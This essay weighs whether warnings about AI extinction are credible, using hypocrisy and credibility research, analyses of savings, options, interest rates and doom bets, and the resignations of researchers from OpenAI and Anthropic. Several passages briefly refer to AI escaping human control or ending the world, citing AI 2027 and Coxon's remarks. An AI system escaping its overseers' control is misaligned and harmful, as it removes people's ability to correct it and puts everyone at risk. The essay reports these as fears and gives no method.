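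Speakers can also gain influence without giving anything up, by arguing for something that would harm them. In 1966 Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had people read newspaper articles in which either a famous prosecutor or a criminal called for changes to the criminal justice system. As Henrich reports, readers moved much further towards the speaker's opinion when the change would have hurt him than when it would have helped him. A criminal who argued against his own interest had more influence than a prosecutor who argued for his. The prosecutor also lost more influence than the criminal did by arguing for his own interest. Henrich suggests that people are warier of prestigious speakers, whose opinions are more likely to spread and who therefore have more to gain from self-serving claims.

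This experiment measured agreement, and it gives less support than it first appears to for AI executives who ask governments to restrict their own products. Readers could easily tell what a prosecutor or a criminal stood to gain, but an AI executive's warning could either attract investors or bring costly restrictions. A junior employee who publicly criticises her employer is a clearer case, because almost anyone can see that she risks her job.

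### When conduct contradicts advice

After Shahzeen Attari gave a seminar on how people perceive energy use, an audience member asked why anyone should listen to her when she had flown to the meeting. In Behavioral Scientist's *No One’s Perfect*, she recalls thinking at the time that her own behaviour had nothing to do with her findings. She then tested whether audiences agree, working with David Krantz and Elke Weber.

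Attari, Krantz and Weber published their first study in 2016 and a larger one, *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, in 2019. For the larger study, they recruited 3,646 people in the United States. Each read about a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised people to fly less and save energy at home, and who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When an audience member asked about the researcher's own home, he described either a modest one with a low energy bill or a large one with a high bill.

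Participants then rated six statements about the researcher, and Attari and colleagues combined the ratings into a credibility score from −1 to +1. The researcher with the modest home averaged 0.51 and the one with the large home 0.07. The gap was similar in the 2016 study, where the averages were 0.55 and 0.00.

Part of this gap comes from the credibility measure itself. One of its six statements is that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and in one version of the story it plainly isn't. That statement alone could lower the score by as much as 0.33, three-quarters of the gap in the 2019 study. Another statement is that his advocacy is sincere, but the combined score doesn't show how much less sincere he seemed. So the result is good evidence that people notice inconsistency and find a speaker less credible for it, but weaker evidence that they conclude he doesn't believe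 in climate change.

The large home had much less effect on support for his policies. For five of the six, it lowered average support by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For investment in renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

Attari and colleagues also found that people who considered the researcher credible were far more likely to support his proposal. Among those who read about a carbon tax, 69 of the 81 people who gave him the highest credibility scores supported it, compared with 4 of the 34 who gave him the lowest. Part of this gap may exist because people who already hate carbon taxes think less of anyone who proposes one. The comparison between the two homes avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to the stories. It is therefore the better guide to what a researcher would lose by living extravagantly,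 and it shows a smaller effect.

A researcher can also regain credibility. In another experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described researchers who used to fly all over the world, or who used to consume far more energy at home than the average person. Those who had changed their ways were about as credible as researchers with low footprints in the 2016 study. A researcher who had cut his flights to two a year regained about as much credibility as one who had given up flying. If audiences treat AI researchers the same way, they won't hold years of work at a frontier company against someone who has since left.

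These findings don't show that hypocrisy itself was the problem, because people may just disapprove of large energy bills. Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, separated the two by comparing reactions to people who did the same environmental harm with and without preaching against it. In the larger of their two studies, 706 Americans read social media posts about politicians, on subjects such as private jets. Participants found the harmful behaviour less acceptable when the politician had also advocated green principles, rating it 2.83 on average instead of 3.49. The difference was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy and when the politician was on the participant's own side.

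Participants also divided $100 among an environmental charity, a group that denies climate change and an unrelated charity. The money was imaginary, but the researchers promised to donate according to one randomly chosen participant's split. Reading about hypocrisy instead of ordinary harm did not detectably change how much people gave to the environmental charity.

The donations are an imperfect test, because the politicians in the posts hadn't asked anyone to give, but they are consistent with the small change in policy support that Attari and colleagues found. People can think badly of a hypocrite and still support his cause. If the pattern holds for AI, telling the public that researchers don't act on their own warnings would mostly affect people who already opposed regulating AI.

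### Admitting the inconsistency

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation sends a false signal about how they behave. When somebody condemns an act, listeners take it as a sign that she doesn't do it herself. In the experiments, condemning bad behaviour was more convincing than claiming outright to behave well. *The function of hypocrisy norms* builds on this idea, arguing that people object to hypocrisy because society needs moral statements to be reliable signals.

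The theory predicts that a hypocrite should seem worse than a liar. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes a study in which participants read about a character who illegally downloaded music. They thought less of the character for condemning illegal downloading than for directly denying having done it.

It also predicts that people will forgive those who admit the inconsistency, and participants did. They thought no worse of someone who condemned an act while admitting to it than of someone who did the same thing and judged nobody. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help, presumably because it left listeners with a false impression of whether the speaker did what they condemned.

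Yet participants found the climate researcher with the large home much less credible, even though he answered truthfully when someone asked about it. Both results can be right, because they concern different judgements. Jordan and colleagues asked what people thought of a wrongdoer, whereas Attari and colleagues asked whether an expert's advice was any good. Being open may restore a speaker's moral reputation without making the advice more convincing.

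Many people who warn about AI while working on it are open about doing so. For example, an engineer might tell a reporter that her company's work could kill everyone and explain why she has stayed. On this evidence, listeners may not dislike her as they would a hypocrite who hides the inconsistency, but they may still take her warning less seriously than if she had left.

Under the false-signalling account, people are also hypocrites only if they falsely imply that they behave well. An engineer who says that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction is making a forecast, which doesn't imply that she behaves well. She is open to the charge of hypocrisy if she condemns people for building AI, or tells them to stop, while building it herself.

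### Whether too much virtue backfires

Research on "do-gooder derogation" gives a reason to doubt that a bigger sacrifice would impress people more, an assumption that critics who demand one seem to make. People who meet somebody more virtuous than themselves may feel judged and think less of that person to protect their self-image. Minson and Monin studied this effect in 2012, and Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, review similar findings about vegetarians, people who speak up against prejudice, and doctors whose very healthy habits lead patients to avoid them for fear of being judged.

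The researchers recruited 2,362 people online to test whether environmental advocates face the same problem. They analysed answers from 2,204, after dropping those who seemed to be outside the United States. Everyone read about Katherine Branner, who recommends a renewable electricity plan that costs about 10% more than the standard one. Depending on the version, she is either a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour, and she describes her own life in one of three ways.

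- **Unsustainable.** Her home is among the least efficient 5%, she eats a lot of meat, and she has thought about flying less but made no effort to.
- **Somewhat sustainable.** Her home is in the more efficient half, she has signed up for the plan and cut down on meat, and she avoids flying when she can.
- **Highly sustainable.** Her home is in the most efficient 1%, she has signed up for the plan, she eats no meat or cheese, and she never flies.

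| Branner's role and way of life | Her credibility (−1 to +1) | Interest in the plan (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist, unsustainable | 0.18 | 2.57 |
| Scientist, somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 3.08 |
| Scientist, highly sustainable | 0.57 | 2.97 |
| Neighbour, unsustainable | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| Neighbour, somewhat sustainable | 0.59 | 3.05 |
| Neighbour, highly sustainable | 0.56 | 2.95 |

Across the scientist and neighbour versions combined, Branner was far more credible when she lived somewhat sustainably than when she lived unsustainably (d = 1.02). Interest in the plan rose much less (d = 0.28). The credibility score again included a statement about whether she followed her own advice, which accounts for some of the difference between the two effects. In the unsustainable version she also volunteered her failings, even saying that she should eat less meat, but this openness didn't prevent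 the loss of credibility, just as it hadn't for the researcher with the large home.

When she went further and lived an exemplary life, her credibility stayed the same and interest in the plan fell slightly, by an amount that could well be due to chance (d = 0.09). So this experiment is only weak evidence that people resent do-gooders, but much better evidence that they don't reward extra virtue. Sparkman and Attari note that research on giving up meat has found stronger resentment, so the effect may depend on the subject.

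Attari observes in Behavioral Scientist that a demand for consistency has no natural end, because a person can always do more to save energy. A critic could likewise demand more of an AI researcher who has resigned but kept her savings. The participants who read about Branner, however, were satisfied with a decent effort.

The scientist lost more credibility than the neighbour by living unsustainably, and people's interest in the plan also fell more when the scientist proposed it. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people may hold experts to a higher standard. AI researchers speak to the public as experts, so the results for the scientist are probably the better guide to how audiences would treat them.

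Sparkman and Attari also did not find that people resented a virtuous neighbour more than a virtuous scientist. They had expected more resentment of the neighbour, because people compare themselves with those close to them. If comparison does matter in other settings, most of the public has little reason to resent someone who gives up a job at an AI company, because they have no such job to give up. But former colleagues who still have such jobs might feel the departure as a reproach.

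### From solar panels to forecasts

A homeowner with solar panels knows what they cost and how they changed her electricity bill. If she really thinks they were worth buying, a neighbour with a similar roof has good reason to think so too. The mushroom is an even stronger case, because the man who eats it will soon find out whether he was right. In both cases it is reasonable to infer that the person's belief is probably true, because it comes from direct experience.

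Quitting a job doesn't give anyone that kind of experience of the future. A resignation may show what a researcher had already concluded about the danger, but how much weight that conclusion deserves depends on how well people in her position can predict such things.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that solar panels are worth buying. He expects 90% of owners to sincerely recommend them if they are worth buying, and 20% to do so if they aren't. Learning that one owner sincerely recommends them should raise his confidence to about 82%. Now suppose he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at 10%. He thinks 60% of AI researchers would fear extinction if it were coming, and 40% would fear it if it weren't, because they all read the same arguments and work among the same worried people. Learning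 for certain that one researcher is afraid should raise his estimate only to about 14%. He is sure both people are sincere, but the researcher's sincerity is much weaker evidence.

The solar experiments also dealt with advocates who had done what they were asking others to do. Some AI advocacy has the same form. Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave frontier companies, and someone who has already resigned could make that appeal in the way that a solar ambassador with panels on her own roof recommends solar. Her former colleagues could ask her how she found other work and whether she regrets leaving. The solar results give some reason to think that she would persuade more of them than a friend who gave the same advice but stayed.

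Most people who warn about AI ask voters to support a regulator or ask listeners to accept that a catastrophe is likely, so resigning does not set an example of what they ask others to do. The closest experimental result is the small change in support for climate policies, and even that involved a researcher who ignored his own advice about energy. On the available evidence, a resignation should do more to persuade colleagues to resign than to persuade the public that the danger is real.

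The credibility penalties in the climate experiments also need careful interpretation, because the speaker who lost credibility was doing the opposite of what he told other people to do. An AI researcher who keeps her job while calling for an international regulator isn't contradicting her own advice. Her listeners may still think she should resign, but they would need a further argument that her warning obliges her to.

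## The argument that real believers would live differently

Critics who say that a sincere advocate would have resigned, or emptied her pension, are offering an argument of that kind. It has three steps:

1. A person who believed the warning would do a particular thing, such as stop saving for retirement.
2. The advocate hasn't done it.
3. So the advocate doesn't believe the warning.

If the first two steps are true, the third follows. Outsiders often can't check the second, because pensions and brokerage accounts are private. But the first is usually the weak one. A man who expects rain may still leave home without an umbrella because he is only walking to his car or doesn't mind getting wet. We can't predict whether he will take one until we know how likely he thinks rain is, what he wants, and whether he thinks an umbrella would help.

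Matt Ball complains that AI "doomers" haven't changed their lives, but he doesn't specify any of this, including how likely they think extinction is. The first step therefore needs a separate defence for each act critics demand and each level of belief.

### Saving for retirement

Suppose a 35-year-old engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone before she turns 65. Her retirement savings, like the forfeited shares in the earlier example, lose 20% of their expected value. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 0.74% a year, which gives her an 80% chance of avoiding it for all 30 years. Some investment funds charge about that much in annual fees, and people still save through them.

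To see how much less she should save, we can use a common assumption in economics, that a 1% rise in spending is worth the same to a person however rich she is. We also assume that without any risk from AI she would divide her money equally between her working life and her retirement. The table shows how that division changes with her p(doom), and the expected value at 65 of $1,000 saved now if savings grow by 4% a year after inflation. In the ten-year cases, the risk ends after ten years.

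| Her estimate of extinction risk | Risk per year | Expected value of $1,000 at 65 | Share of her money kept for retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $3,240 | 50% |
| 20% over 30 years | 0.74% | $2,590 | 44% |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | $2,920 | 47% |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | $1,620 | 33% |
| 90% within ten years | 20.6% | $320 | 9% |
| 99% within ten years | 36.9% | $30 | 1% |

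Evan Hubinger's published estimate, above 10% within a decade, is close to the third row. An outsider could not tell whether a colleague who shared it had cut her retirement share from 50% to 47%. For someone whose estimate is 90% within ten years, each $1,000 saved has an expected value of only $320, and she should cut her saving by more than four-fifths. If she is still paying as much as she can into a pension, the critic is right that her behavior needs explaining. But even she has reason to save a little, because she will need the money in old age if she turns out to be wrong.

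People change their plans when they expect to die early. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews several studies of this. In Malawi, families saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. So a critic can reasonably expect someone who is nearly certain of extinction to plan differently too.

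Fear of nuclear war would be a closer comparison, but the evidence is unclear. An earlier forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cites studies in which people who feared nuclear war saved less, while their 2023 draft says Cold War surveys found that such people saved more.

Some beliefs about AI give people a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a future in which AI does the work that people now do, and wealthier households control more of that AI labour. Households in the model compete for it by saving at extremely high rates. An engineer who expects AI to take her job some years before it threatens her life could sincerely fear extinction and still save more than her neighbours.

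### Betting against the stock market

Tyler Cowen applies the argument to investing. He thinks people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe should be betting, in one way or another, that share prices will fall. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he listed ten excuses he had heard for not doing so, including "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?", and called all of them wrong.

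The writer Tom Chivers gave a fuller version of that reply, which Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so shorting shares would probably lose him money. He also sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, in which case he couldn't collect his winnings.

Cowen answered that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money put options. A put option is the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. An out-of-the-money put sets that price below the current one, so it is cheap and pays well only after a large fall. Cowen argues that most of the bad scenarios include a period of visible trouble in which share prices would fall and the holder could cash in. If the trouble never comes, the buyer loses only what the options cost, as with insurance.

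This is a good answer to the claim that betting on disaster could never pay. Whether the bet is worth making depends on how likely the buyer thinks a visible crisis is. Suppose, with invented figures, that $5,000 buys puts that pay $100,000 if share prices crash within a year. The buyer then breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5%. Suppose also that the chance of a crash for ordinary reasons is 4%, and that the difference is the seller's margin.

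- **An advocate who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year.** If she thinks half of such catastrophes would begin with a crash she could profit from, she should put the total chance of a crash at 4.5%. The puts are worth $4,500 to her on average, $500 less than they cost.
- **An advocate who puts it at 20% a year.** On the same assumption, she should put the chance of a crash at 14%, which makes the puts worth $14,000. If she expects only one catastrophe in twenty to give that kind of warning, she just breaks even.

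People buy home insurance even though it loses them money on average, because they would badly need the money after a fire. Cowen could argue that puts are worth buying for the same reason. But an advocate may think that extra money would do her little good in the last months before a catastrophe, or that her savings would already get her through a crash.

Cowen doesn't accept that the end might come too suddenly for anyone to profit. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he asks why advocates who can already see the danger think nobody else will see it as the evidence grows. This is a fair challenge to someone who expects years of worsening incidents. But other people could become frightened without share prices falling, because AI companies might be earning huge profits right up to the catastrophe. Cowen calls the sudden-end view absurd but "not logically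 self-contradictory", and people can sincerely hold absurd views.

Many advocates do invest in line with their beliefs, but they bet on rising prices. Yglesias (2026) says in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. He explains that they believe AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and that the first belief matters far more to an investor. He still finds it "a little embarrassing" that their advice looks so much like that of people who aren't worried.

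Cowen replies to such cases that owning shares proves nothing, because shares usually earn a normal return even if the owner is wrong about AI. Signalling theory supports him, since a pretender would be happy to own Nvidia too. But Yglesias also knows prominent safety advocates who recommend large purchases of out-of-the-money call options on index funds. These options, the reverse of Cowen's puts, expire worthless unless the market rises sharply, so someone who didn't expect a boom would expect to lose money on them. Buying them is good evidence that someone believes AI will be extremely powerful, but not that she believes it might kill everyone.

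### Interest rates and the beliefs of investors

Cowen also thinks that market prices offer "zero support" for predictions of doom. Share prices are a poor test of whether investors fear doom. Extinction would make shares worthless, but safe and powerful AI could raise company profits, so, as Chow and colleagues point out, a high share price could reflect a little fear and a lot of hope. They argue that interest rates are a better guide, because fear and hope should both push rates up.

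Someone who expects to die soon has little reason to save, and someone who expects to be rich soon has little reason to save either. If enough people felt either way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. The simplest version of the theory is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and ρ is people's preference for having money sooner, including their risk of dying before they can use it. g is the expected growth rate, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time.

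With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ. If all investors saw a 20% chance of extinction over 30 years, the rate would rise only from 3% to about 3.7%, but a 90% chance within ten years would add more than 20 percentage points.

Actual rates were far below that when Chow and colleagues wrote their forum post. The real rate on 30-year US government debt averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors as a group expected neither explosive growth nor extinction over the next 30 to 50 years.

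This argument is about whether the warning is true, and a sincere advocate can think that investors are mistaken. But Chow and colleagues add that anyone who thinks so could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety, or bet that rates will rise. The bet pays as soon as enough other investors become frightened or expect a boom, so it doesn't require a crash. A critic could therefore ask why so few advocates have made it.

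An advocate could reply that the link between AI and interest rates is too uncertain to bet on. Disasters that leave survivors are thought to lower rates, because people save more to protect themselves, and many people who warn about AI also expect such disasters. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a related point in their draft, that if AI creates new products people very much want, money will still be valuable to them when they are richer, so they will have reason to save it. This weakens the link between growth and interest rates, but not the link between extinction and interest rates.

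Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which AI that can do most human work raises economic growth from 2% to 11%, while the interest rate on safe investments falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). He concludes that people should be cautious about using bond yields, the returns investors earn on bonds, to judge what the market expects from AI.

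Bond yields have moved in the direction that Maresca's model allows. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

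If those releases had mainly made investors more afraid of extinction, the Ramsey rule predicts that yields would have risen. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average fall could mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of either extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Yields could also have fallen because investors expected slower growth in consumption, because AI was making wealthy people richer and they were putting the money into safe bonds, or because investors thought AI would improve the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't show which explanation is right. Since economists disagree even about whether AI should raise or lower rates, an advocate who hasn't bet on higher rates has given the critic almost no evidence about what she believes.

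### Bets the doubter pays in advance

An ordinary bet on human extinction can't work, because if the pessimist wins, nobody will be alive to pay. The economist Bryan Caplan solved this in January 2017 by paying $100 up front to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI since at least 2008 and later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date.

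Yudkowsky has the use of $100 for 13 years and repays it only if the world survives. Whether that is a good deal for him depends on how likely he thinks doom is and on how much he prefers money now to money later. If he discounts future money at a rate d per year, leaving aside the chance of doom, he breaks even when the probability of doom is:

p = 1 − (1 + d)^13 / 2

| Yearly discount rate, after inflation | Probability of doom by 2030 at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
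|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

At a discount rate of 3%, someone who took this bet purely to make money would have to put the chance of doom by 2030 above 27%. At 5.5%, he could take it without fearing AI at all. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan. A borrower wouldn't have to repay a mortgage after the world ended either, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% after inflation would do better there, however much she fears AI.

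Yudkowsky's reason for making the bet also makes it poor evidence of his beliefs. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost a bet. He asked Caplan to bet on humanity's survival to exploit Caplan's record, and said the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". Another commenter noted that $100 was a trivial sum.

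In a later bet, the pessimist accepted harsher terms. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 2030. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at more than 18% a year after inflation. With a discount rate of 3%, he would need to put the chance of doom by then at about 44% to break even. Few people who don't expect doom would borrow on those terms, although $250 isn't much to pay for public attention.

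Larger bets would be more informative but harder to arrange. If the pessimist spends the money, the doubter may never get it back. If she keeps it safe so that she can repay, she gets no benefit from having it early. A pessimist who declines a large bet may therefore just be unwilling to put up her house as security, and a doubter who won't offer one may not trust her to repay.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and says they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Suppose an advocate could borrow $100,000 at 8% a year after inflation and repay it all, about $216,000, after ten years. If she puts the chance of extinction within the decade at 10%, she should expect to repay about $194,000 on average for $100,000 of extra spending now, which is a bad deal for most people. At 90%, she should expect to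 repay about $22,000, so Caplan has a point about people that certain. Even then, she faces a one-in-ten chance of a debt that could ruin her, and she might care more about stopping the catastrophe than about a few years of luxury.

### The claim that believers would turn violent

After Jacob Coxon resigned, some people refused to accept that AI researchers think their work could kill everyone. One reason they gave, according to Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, was that anyone who really believed this would be violently attacking the industry instead of posting online.

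This version of the first step leaves out morality. A person who thinks that AI may kill people has the same reasons as anyone else not to kill or injure them. She may also think that violence is wrong even when it seems likely to save lives, and she knows that people who have talked themselves into violence for a good cause have often been mistaken about what it would achieve. During the Cold War, many people feared that a nuclear war would destroy civilisation. Almost none of them attacked those who ran the weapons programmes, but we don't usually conclude that their fear was fake.

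Violence would also probably defeat its purpose. Goedecke points out that no one could stop every data centre, so if one company were attacked, the others would carry on. He adds that many researchers think a well-designed superintelligence could save humanity and that someone will build one anyway, so they want careful people to get there first. Advocates who want new laws or an international agreement need the support of voters and politicians, who would have good reason to distrust a movement that hurt people.

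On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, had posted in the online forums of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and Stop AI, which protests at AI companies. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

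PauseAI said that he had posted 34 messages on its server over two years and that none explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped taking part when he was told it would.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She called that work "democratic change through democratic means", and said she then had to split her time between it and questions about an attack that had nothing to do with her group. Violence meant to help a cause can harm it in this way. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

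Others disagreed about whether the warnings were to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns could fuel resentment.

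Weiss-Blatt may be right that alarming language has risks, and advocates have reason to choose their words carefully. But that concern only makes sense if some listeners take the warnings seriously, so it can't support the claim that nobody believes them. One violent person also doesn't show how a typical believer behaves. If nearly every sincere advocate would reject violence, we can't judge an advocate's sincerity from her peaceful conduct. It is also reckless to tell people that they could prove their sincerity by hurting someone, because somebody might do it.

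### When inaction counts as evidence

People often fail to act on beliefs that nobody doubts they hold. Many smokers know that cigarettes may kill them, and many people who are certain they will die never write a will. People put off unpleasant tasks and keep old habits. An AI researcher who set up her pension contributions at 25 may never have reconsidered them, even though she has since come to fear human extinction.

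Hope also leads people to act as if things will go well. A couple who think there is a one-in-four chance of catastrophe may still have a child, because they want a family if it doesn't happen. People who campaign against dangerous AI are usually trying to bring about a future in which their savings and their children's education will matter, so it makes sense for them to prepare for it.

Other acts would do little to reduce the risk. An accountant who fears AI could give up her evenings to campaign, but she may think that one more volunteer would barely matter, even if she believes the danger to everyone is enormous. That would explain why she doesn't campaign, but not why she hasn't changed her savings, which she controls completely.

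Failing to act on a professed belief is stronger evidence of insincerity when the act would be easy, would clearly benefit someone who held the belief, and there is no other good reason to refuse. Suppose a man says there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. A friend offers him $10,000 now in return for $20,000 in 2036 if they are both alive, with no collateral and no publicity. He has no better way to borrow and would enjoy spending the money. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that 70% of people who sincerely held his view would accept, and 10% of people who only claimed to hold it. If he refuses, an observer who had given him a 50% chance of being sincere should lower it to 25%.

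The same refusal from someone with a p(doom) of 10% would be almost no evidence of insincerity, because she would expect to repay $18,000 on average. Declining a large sacrifice is also weak evidence of insincerity because, as noted earlier, most sincere people decline it too.

The man's refusal might also show that he believes something weaker than he says. He may have quoted the figure his arguments lead to, while making his financial decisions with a lower one that allows for those arguments being wrong. Or he may have exaggerated to get attention. In either case he could still think there is a 20% chance of extinction, which would be a very serious warning. The critic would then have good reason to doubt the 90%, but not to conclude that he isn't afraid. The critic could find out more by asking him which of his plans would change if he thought the chance was only 1%. If he has never thought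 about it, he probably doesn't use the 90% figure to make decisions.

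## Resignations, forfeited equity and the argument over staying

Outsiders can see whether an AI researcher has resigned, but they usually can't see what she gave up, because share grants and severance terms are private. Between 2023 and 2026, at least seven people left leading AI companies with a public warning. Some gave up far more than others, and in most cases the only evidence of how much is their own account.

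### Leaving without a known loss

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, as Lichtenberg recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Hinton was 75, had sold a company to Google for $44 million ten years earlier, and told interviewers that his age was one reason for leaving. Someone in his position who thought AI was harmless would have lost little by retiring, so his resignation alone is weak evidence of what he believed. It was probably harder for him to tell The New York Times that he no longer thought general AI was decades away, as he long had, and that part of him regretted his life's work. Few people who were only pretending to worry would say that about the research that made them famous.

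Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to TIME, OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to the problem his team worked on, but the team struggled to get what it needed. Sam Altman thanked him and said the company was committed to doing more. That August, Altman promised at least 20% of computing power for safety efforts across the whole company, which is a looser target because many kinds of work count as safety.

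Leike soon joined Anthropic, where he helps to lead similar research. The move fits well with his complaint that OpenAI neglected safety research, since he expected Anthropic to support it, although an engineer who cites extinction and then joins a rival frontier company has often just fallen out with his manager. Leike's move is good evidence that he distrusted OpenAI, but no evidence that he thought companies should stop building AI.

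Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". He said he hoped to study poetry, which suggests he wasn't using the warning to advance his career. But his letter described AI as only one of several connected crises, so we can't tell from his departure how much of his alarm was about AI.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. He doesn't mention equity. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports, and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening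 its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

All these people gave up good jobs, but not necessarily their equity. Axios presumes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety did so after their shares had vested. If so, they gave up future pay but kept the shares.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the price of silence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement. Vox reported in May that those who signed promised never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested.

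Kokotajlo refused to sign. The equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he said it made up roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

After the Vox report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within days OpenAI removed the clause from its standard paperwork, told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Anthropic, which had put similar promises in some severance agreements, also backed down after the criticism of OpenAI.

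Kokotajlo therefore lost nothing in the end, but his refusal is still better evidence of sincerity than most of the resignations. The relevant loss is the one he expected when he refused. Even if he thought there was only a 50% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, his expected loss was $850,000.

Exhaustion or a bad manager might explain why someone would leave a company, but not why he turned down $1.7 million after leaving rather than sign OpenAI's agreement. He also had little reason to expect that refusing would make him famous, because OpenAI kept the agreement secret. His refusal suggests that he had something to say about OpenAI and wanted to be free to say it.

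Kokotajlo's refusal is most directly evidence that he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI. His later work makes it unlikely that he wanted this because of a scandal unrelated to extinction, since he went on to found the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a forecast of how advanced AI might escape human control.

### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of what it knows from enormous amounts of text. His work made AI more capable, whereas most of the prominent people who had left with warnings worked on safety. He left on 8 September 2026. In a TIME interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and that "they're not under control".

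He told Axios the next day that Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before their stock vests, and that he had left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This supported his claim in the original post that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt".

But Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported value of more than $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He benefits if frightening talk raises the value of every AI company, but loses if it leads to a ban on more capable models, which he suggested might be necessary. His remaining shares give him mixed motives, though accusing OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives would be an unlikely way to promote it.

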